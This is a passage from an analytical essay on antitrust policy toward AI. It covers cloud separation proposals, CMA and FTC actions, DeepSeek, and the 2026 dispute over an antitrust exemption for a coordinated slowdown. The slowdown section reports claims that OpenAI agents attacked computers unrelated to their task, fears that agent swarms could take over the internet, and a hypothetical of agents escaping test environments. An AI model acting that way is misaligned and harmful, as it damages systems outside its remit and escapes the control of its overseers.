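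The duty would probably help the start-up more in a shortage, since the provider could not serve itself first. A regulator would need records of who asked for chips, who got them and why. It might also have to rely on complaints from start-ups that are afraid to upset their supplier.

Under structural separation, the provider must sell its model division. The new owner then actually pays the $72 million, and the provider no longer gains if the start-up fails. The provider could still give a large customer a discount or refuse to serve a small one, so the authors treat a non-discrimination duty as a useful addition to separation.

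Existing AI partnerships would suffer more. If the law followed the Hepburn Act and covered minority stakes, Amazon and Google would have to sell their shares in Anthropic or stop hosting its models. Anthropic would lose two investors that want it to succeed partly because it fills their data centres. A non-discrimination duty would let the investments continue, but Anthropic could lose any special discounts. A developer without a cloud provider as a partner would most clearly benefit under either rule.

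### Where the Open Markets Institute goes further

The Open Markets Institute shares most of this programme but is less tentative. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) calls for the largest platforms to give up ownership and control of their cloud businesses, and for government to regulate cloud computing as a public utility. Narechania and Sitaraman say only that separating the cloud "could be useful", and leave open whether Congress, an agency or the courts should do it. The institute also wants the data that dominant platforms collect while providing essential services to be treated as public, with rules on who may use it.

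Much of the institute's plan nonetheless relies on ordinary enforcement. The institute wants regulators to use existing laws first and create new institutions only where strictly necessary. It calls on them to block further mergers, investments and partnerships that give large platforms control of AI, undo some existing ones, and enforce copyright against companies that train on other people's work. These demands face the same legal limits as any merger or monopoly case. The institute also joined ten other groups in a December 2023 letter, organised by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), that asked the White House to explore structural separation, non-discrimination rules and public options for AI.

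In 2024 the institute published a roadmap, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, with support from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and competes with several of the companies concerned. Digital Watch's *Mozilla and Open Markets warn about big tech monopolising AI* reports that the roadmap urged regulators around the world to cooperate and argued that competition would make AI more innovative and transparent. The cooperation it called for did not depend on Congress creating a new regulator.

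The Open Markets Institute set out the utility proposal more fully in May 2025 in *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, which recommends a dedicated regulator that would audit cloud providers, run stress tests, require interoperability and guarantee access on fair terms. The dominant companies would have to sell their cloud businesses, which would become independent firms. Public computing would hold sensitive government data and serve underserved researchers, charities and start-ups, but it would not replace private providers. Governments would also move some of their own spending away from the three largest providers.

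The institute cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as evidence of the danger. A faulty update from a security company crashed Windows computers around the world. That would have happened whoever owned the cloud, so the example supports the institute's case for stress tests better than its case for a break-up.

Ramzanali (2025) also supports the comparison with utilities, likening the concentration of cloud computing to that of banking, telecommunications and air travel, all of which governments regulate heavily. But they do so for different reasons. Bank rules mainly protect depositors and prevent panics, while aviation rules are now mostly about safety. The closest parallel to the cloud is probably the telephone network, which other businesses had to use to reach their customers.

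The institute has taken the same message to governments in the US and Europe. In a March 2025 submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, the Open Markets Institute (2025) argued that a fairer market would also serve national security. In Europe, it warned that a planned EU law on cloud and AI would fall short unless the law dealt directly with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Max von Thun, its director for Europe, asked in the institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* why Europe should accept foreign control of its cloud when it would not accept foreign control of its power grid. His argument is about sovereignty, so replacing the three companies with European monopolies would satisfy it.

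### From market power to political power

For many antimonopoly writers, the most important reason to act is political. Narechania and Sitaraman spread the argument over several parts of their article. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A few companies control the chips, computing and models that AI depends on.
2. This control makes the companies, their executives and their shareholders much richer.
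3. Rich companies and individuals have more influence over government than other people do.
4. If most people get information through a few companies' models, those companies can also shape public debate.
5. The companies can use their influence to weaken or block rules that would restrain them, and so keep their control.

The authors support the claim about concentration with market shares for chips and cloud computing. They give no shares for models, but argue that a few firms will probably dominate because data and computing are expensive. They also have evidence that money brings influence, from research on American politics in which companies and trade associations had outsized influence and the wealthy usually got their way when they disagreed with the majority. Political scientists still argue about the size of that effect, partly because rich and middle-income Americans often want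 the same policies. None of this research measures the influence of AI companies in particular.

The evidence that AI concentration will widen inequality is thinner. It consists mostly of general figures on American wealth and a prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that AI will bring great wealth to an elite. The claim about public debate rests on reasoning about free speech. A model used by hundreds of millions of people could plausibly influence what they think about, but the authors offer no study of a company using one that way. The Open Markets Institute's *envisioning and governing ai in the public interest*, which describes the institute's current programme, likewise lists political distortion by dominant AI companies as a subject to investigate.

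Narechania and Sitaraman, like Khan, rely mainly on the history of online platforms to support the claim that companies will use their power to block regulation. They connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little about a technology to regulate it well early on, and its owners are too entrenched later.

Even if every step is right, breaking up the companies might not reduce their influence on government much. An independent cloud company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could still hire lobbyists, and several such companies could lobby together through a trade association. Separation would restrict what each company controls, but limits on lobbying and political donations would address its political influence more directly.

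### Objections and replies

Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that integration can make products better and that separation would sacrifice some of that benefit. They compare this tradeoff to the dispute over whether cable companies should open their lines to competing internet providers, in which the companies said they needed control of the network to make it work well. They say they do not know whether integrating chips and cloud computing does more good than harm. They would leave those two layers together for now and separate the cloud from the models above it.

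This answers only part of the objection. The authors acknowledge that a company can also gain by designing chips for particular models and applications. Google makes its own chips and trains Gemini on them, and a rule separating the cloud from models would split that work between two companies. The two could still cooperate by contract, as Nvidia does with its customers, but working that way would probably be slower, and each company might guard its secrets.

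Opponents also fear that regulation will discourage investment, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Trinko*. A company may not build a data centre if it must share it with competitors on equal terms. The authors reply that fair access encourages investment by everyone who depends on the infrastructure. They point to the internet, where services flourished under rules that kept network owners from controlling what ran over their lines. The draft also cited the regulated airline industry, but the published version does not.

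The internet example answers the objectors well on applications but less well on data centres, which are what they have in mind. AI infrastructure is a risky investment. Even if regulators set prices that allow a reasonable return, a provider may build less if it expects a modest profit when demand is strong and a large loss when demand is weak. A non-discrimination duty without price controls would be less likely to discourage building, but the provider could still charge everyone a high price.

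They respond least well to the objection of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Critics of utility regulation often cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, which ended up protecting railway and trucking companies from competition until Congress loosened the rules in 1980. Narechania and Sitaraman do not discuss capture by name, but they argue that agencies are more accountable to the public than courts are, and they acknowledge in a footnote that badly designed rules can keep new companies out.

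But if large AI companies have as much political influence as the authors believe, they will use it on a new regulator too. That strengthens the case for structural separation over rules that need constant supervision. A company can lobby an agency every year about what counts as equal treatment, but it can't so easily dispute whether it owns an AI developer.

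## Where the views conflict and what the record shows

### Can existing law reach AI deals in time?

Structural separation would generally need new legislation. In the meantime, agencies have had to judge AI deals under merger law, and the CMA has done so most often. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it decided five cases and blocked none of the deals.

| Deal | Decision | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
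| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No power to review: Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Power to review, but no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to review: Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25% |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | No power to review: Google had not gained material influence |
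| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | No power to review: Microsoft had influence already and had not moved up to control |

The Inflection decision stretched the law furthest. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying any shares, and the CMA decided that a team with its know-how could count as a business under merger law. A large company therefore can't escape review in Britain just by hiring a firm's staff instead of buying the firm. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and much stronger competitors.

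Timing limited the CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. British law treats a move from material influence to control as a new merger, but the CMA cannot normally review an acquisition of material influence that became public years earlier. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, which left only the question of whether Microsoft had since gained control. After 15 months the CMA decided that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft's computing. The CMA never assessed whether the partnership harmed competition, and it warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

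Parliament has partly closed the gap that let the Amazon deal through. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company supplies at least a third of some product in the UK and has more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a link to the country. Amazon might well meet that test through its cloud business, although the CMA would still have to find material influence.

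No US antitrust case against the three partnerships in the FTC's 6(b) study appears to have followed the study. The companies changed the deals themselves. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and OpenAI later signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Opponents of early enforcement can fairly say that OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft without a court order. But the threat of enforcement may have helped, and the Anthropic deal looks like circular spending on a larger scale than anything FTC staff studied.

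Nvidia reportedly reached a deal in 2026 for Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. If the deal is an outright purchase, enforcers could examine under merger law whether Nvidia might use the site to steer developers towards its own chips.

Enforcers can also lose a case by waiting. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A federal judge ruled against the agency in November 2025 because it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. Khan's supporters can reasonably conclude that the FTC should have stopped the purchases at the time, while her critics can answer that a new competitor arrived despite them.

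Courts and agencies have had more effect on AI where a company already had a monopoly in another market. Federal judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google the default. In September 2025, he barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for search and for its Gemini app. Google had no monopoly in chatbots, but Mehta wanted to stop it from using the same tactics there. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI developers.

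In the Google search case, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he thought generative AI companies had become a more serious threat to Google than any ordinary search engine had been for years. The Justice Department had earlier asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025, after Anthropic objected, because a forced sale might have unintended effects on AI. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026, so a higher court could still change the remedy.

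The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI summaries and the conversational "AI Mode" in Google's search engine but not the separate Gemini assistant, an exclusion the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 it proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features without disappearing from ordinary search results. This approach is quicker than a monopolization case and deals with AI while people's habits are still forming, but it does little about a company such as OpenAI, which has no older monopoly to regulate.

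The stated subject of the FTC's large AI investigation is consumer protection. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of AI agents going rogue. The investigation relies on the part of the FTC's mandate covering deceptive or harmful treatment of consumers. The agency could win a case on those grounds without showing that any developer had market power, and winning would not open the market to competitors.

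Khan told ABC News that people should take reports of the probe "with a huge grain of salt" because the FTC had lost its independence. She said its chair, Ferguson, had made plain that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. Trump had removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. The probe came to light one day after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, so companies under investigation are also partners in the administration's policy. This weakens the enforcers' case for relying on existing powers, because those powers are dependable only if the officials who hold them are, but it doesn't show that the investigation is a sham.

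### Will AI stay concentrated?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. The company said the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors doubted that good AI required so many chips.

Khan saw DeepSeek as a warning about monopoly. In a *New York Times* essay that February, she argued that American technology giants had protected themselves from competition and grown complacent, and that Washington should stop protecting them as national champions. Critics of her approach concluded that intervention was unnecessary, because a little-known company could not have caught up so quickly if computing and data were the barriers that enforcers had described.

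DeepSeek is weaker evidence than either side suggested. The $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips, and the company was well resourced, with backing from a hedge fund that had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors. Khan's reading is also weak, because American developers were competing hard with one another before DeepSeek appeared, and it is hard to see complacency in their spending. Critics are right that one good entrant is evidence against the claim that the market for models is closed. But DeepSeek still depended on chip suppliers, and its success is little evidence either way on whether the market for chips or cloud computing is open.

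Prices support the critics more strongly. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Any company can sell access to an open-weight model, which limits what others can charge for similar quality. A business that needs to sort invoices or summarise letters can often use one of these models instead of a leading firm's.

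It costs far more to build the best model than to match last year's. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, quickly reached the front rank with billions of dollars and one of the world's largest data centres. Anthropic got there with money and computing from cloud providers. Newcomers can therefore enter if they can raise that much money or find a partner that already has it. Meanwhile, the five largest owners of AI computing increased their combined share between early 2024 and the end of 2025, a period that includes DeepSeek's breakthrough.

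Low prices could also precede consolidation. Many developers have sold AI at a loss, with investors covering the difference. If the investors stop, those developers will have to merge, sell or close, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon can draw on profits from their other businesses. In November 2026, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, raised the prospect of consolidation after a bust.

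American merger law might allow some of this, because a company can defend buying a competitor by showing that the competitor is about to fail, could not reorganise in bankruptcy and has no other reasonable buyer. In a general slump, more AI developers could meet that test, and the most likely buyers would be the companies that enforcers worry about most.

The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s gives some support to both sides. Several carriers went bankrupt, and by early 2006 two regional telephone companies had bought AT&T and MCI, the main long-distance carriers. But the crash also left a lot of cheap fibre-optic cable, which later helped internet companies grow. A glut of cheap data centres might do the same for AI start-ups, although AI chips lose value much faster than cable. On this evidence, concentration seems most likely to last in computing and among the most advanced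 models, and least likely to last among the cheaper models that most businesses could use.

### Should rivals be allowed to agree to slow down?

The dispute over an antitrust exemption began with the worry, which Khan shares, that competition pushes developers to take risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

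Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

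In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) described the legal request as a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety conversations. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Much of the later argument confused this waiver with permission to limit progress together, which would be much broader.

Suppose three developers discover that their agents can escape from a common type of test environment. If they tell one another about the flaw and how to fix it, each can still release its next model whenever it likes. Customers get safer products and lose no choice. If the three agree on a test that every model should pass, the risk to competition is somewhat greater, since they might choose one that only large companies can afford. If they agree that nobody will release a more capable model before June, customers must wait,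 and no developer can win them by releasing sooner. Economists would call that a restriction of output, whatever the reason.

A court would probably judge the first two arrangements by weighing harm against benefit. The third could conflict with *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which engineers had agreed not to compete on price, saying that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers might argue that their case is different because a temporary limit makes the product better, but they would be taking a serious risk.

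Alvaro Bedoya, one of the two Democratic commissioners Trump removed, thinks companies can cooperate on safety without a change in the law (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Under President Obama, the government made clear that companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks, and airlines already exchange sensitive safety data. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, also cited the airlines. He said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not expect to need a waiver. These examples make a good case that AI companies can share safety information, but they don't settle whether the companies could lawfully agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

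Zephyr Teachout, an antimonopoly law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken one of the public's best protections. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, and investors have a reason not to fund a careless one. A cartel could escape that pressure and gain political power. Her argument is strongest for harms that a company could afford to pay for. Liability is a poor deterrent to a disaster that would bankrupt the developer many times over, which is the kind Amodei has in mind. Teachout replies that investors would refuse to finance such a product.

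*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" but still proposes a way to structure safety talks. Yildirim reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called it a cartel by another name. Gomez competes with the companies concerned, so he has an interest in the outcome. But competition law is also supposed to protect people in his position, because a few leading companies could write standards that suit themselves.

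The Trump administration was hostile for similar reasons. Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations together, because the regulations could keep out newcomers while the exemption shielded the companies from competing with one another. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) noted that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk.

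The design of Amodei's plan gives another reason for suspicion. Cartels often collapse because members secretly cheat. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside each company because they would make cheating on a safety agreement much harder, but they could also help an agreement against customers' interests last longer. An exemption would at least have to specify what the evaluators could pass on to competitors.

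The idea had some support in Congress, where Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to ease safety cooperation between AI developers. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. An American exemption would not apply in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies there must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

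Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, on 18 September 2026. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's supportive reply as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

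The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. Their difficulty is proving an agreement. Competitors may lawfully respond to each other's public statements, and Altman said that OpenAI also wanted to "pace the frontier" without committing it to a particular speed. The cooperation Lehane confirmed was on safety and may have involved only exchanging information. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they received worse products as a result. The court had not certified a class as of 3 October, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, so the case did not yet represent other subscribers.

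Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers anonymously and gave no count, so the answers are better evidence of what experts argue than of how many hold each view. One expert recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, doubted that agencies should weigh lost competition against safety at all. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

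Several of them suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The main drawback of these letters is that they do not stop private lawsuits. A letter could have reassured Anthropic about the government and still left it facing *Buist*, and the fear of triple damages may discourage even lawful cooperation. This is the best argument for some statutory protection, but it supports protecting information sharing far more than it supports letting companies limit output.

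Government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey a legal speed limit have not made an agreement with one another, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law with testing, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Ferguson's worry about rules that keep out newcomers would still apply, but elected officials would set the companies' pace and answer to voters for it.
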